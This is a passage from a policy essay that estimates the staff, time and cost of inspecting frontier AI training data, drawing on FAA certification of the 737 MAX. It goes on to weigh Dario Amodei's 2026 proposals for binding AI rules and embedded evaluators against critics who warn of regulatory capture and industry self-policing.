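For now, a regulator could combine a commitment with on-site sampling, and rerun a small part of the training when it has reason for suspicion. These methods help establish which data a developer used, but whether those data are adequate remains a matter of judgement.

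### Staff, time and money

Certifying an aircraft takes a great deal of the regulator's time. The FAA told Congress in 2019 that its staff had spent 110,000 hours on the 737 MAX over five years, or about 65 person-years at 1,700 working hours a year. That work still did not reveal what was wrong with MCAS. The figure excludes the manufacturer's own costs, which are probably much larger.

Inspecting training data is a narrower job than certifying a whole aircraft, so aircraft certification costs are a poor guide to what it would cost. The next table gives a rough estimate for one frontier model, based on invented but plausible workloads.

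| Task | Workload | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Trace entries in the training log to their sources | 300 entries at one hour each | 300 |
| Check language labels | 400 documents in each of 50 languages at two minutes each | 670 |
| Test the developer's search for planted test questions | Preparation and review | 200 |
| Test the filter for hazardous text | Secure facility and specialist review | 200 |
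| Interviews, follow-up and report | Four people for about a month | 600 |

The total is nearly 2,000 hours, or about $400,000 at $200 an hour. Rerunning 3% of a $200 million training run would add $6 million, so it makes sense to reserve that check for cases of serious doubt. The inspectors would probably also have to use the developer's chips for the rerun, since few regulators have enough of their own.

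If ten developers each released four models a year, a regulator would need about 47 full-time inspectors, which a large government could afford. For comparison, the Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff for all its tasks. Recruiting people who understand a frontier training pipeline would be harder, because developers want to hire the same people and can pay them more. Fees would help cover the cost, as they do at EASA, which charges applicants for certification.

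Inspectors would also need agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation on the grounds that the measurement methods, threshold definitions and organisations to assess developers mostly do not exist yet. A government that passed a law on training data now would have the same problem.

Speed is also a problem. A regulator would need almost 200 people per model to fit the FAA's 110,000 hours into a four-month development cycle. The 2,000 hours in the table would take seven people two months. Inspectors could shorten the work by approving the developer's record-keeping system once and then examining only what had changed, much as EASA does with an approved design organisation. They could also spread the work over the training run, as in the four software reviews, by examining the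 plan and taking the commitment before training, sampling the log during it, and testing the developer's searches and filters at the end.

An inspection that costs $400,000 would add 0.2% to the cost of a $200 million model, but 40% to the cost of a $1 million one. The EU has faced a similar problem with the AI Act. A 2021 study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for high-risk AI. A small company would struggle to pay that even if its product were simple.

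Most small developers build on someone else's model, so a rule could hold them responsible only for the data they add. Open-weight developers that publish their training data, as the OLMo team does, would need little confidential inspection because anyone can examine the data. A developer that publishes only the weights should get no such concession, because it cannot recall them after release.

### The dispute over outside inspection

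Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI with aviation in arguing for binding rules. On 30 November he published a more detailed outline for US legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five headings are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and the pace of progress across the industry.

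Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes a proposal for government agencies, or organisations they license, to test every frontier model for risks such as biological weapons and cyber attacks. The government could block a release or further training under a defined administrative process. Developers would also have to give evaluators working inside the company roughly the same access as employees.

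None of the five principles is specifically about training data, but embedded evaluators with an employee's access could sample a training log without waiting for a scheduled audit. This kind of access would have helped with MCAS, which changed between the FAA's reviews. Anthropic says it has already begun working with such evaluators.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. He wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). He added that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

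Sacks is right about the fixed costs of inspection, but only if the rules apply to everyone. The policy that Amodei proposed in June would make testing mandatory above a threshold of computing power (*Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts*, 2026). Most custom AI models for businesses would fall well below any sensible threshold. A critic could answer that a growing company would cross the threshold just as it became a serious competitor, and that officials could lower the threshold later. VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates have long warned about smaller models, especially those that people can download and modify, which a high threshold would leave out.

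Another criticism concerns who is making the proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Karpf agreed that competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position might benefit from rules that slow everyone down.

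Amodei partly concedes the point about self-regulation in his November essay, where Stanton quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that ignored the safeguards could endanger the public. This rebuts the case for leaving safety to companies, but a leading company that drafts the law would still have a conflict of interest. Legislators can judge each proposal on its merits and still refuse to let developers choose the thresholds or the inspectors.

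The choice of inspectors matters more than their access. Boeing's representatives had full access because they worked there, but some still did not tell the FAA what they knew. An embedded evaluator whose contract the developer can end would face similar pressure. A public authority should therefore appoint the evaluators, pay them from fees that developers cannot withhold, and move them between companies every few years.

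Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised to make AI a priority, but a public affairs professor told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

Inspecting data records would be easier to defend against the charge of regulatory capture than a full licensing system. It would cost a frontier developer very little compared with training, and the regulator would not need the power to stop a release. If a developer could not trace its data or find planted test questions, the regulator could publish the failure and bar it from making claims that depended on those records. Decisions to block a model could then depend on tests of what the model can do.
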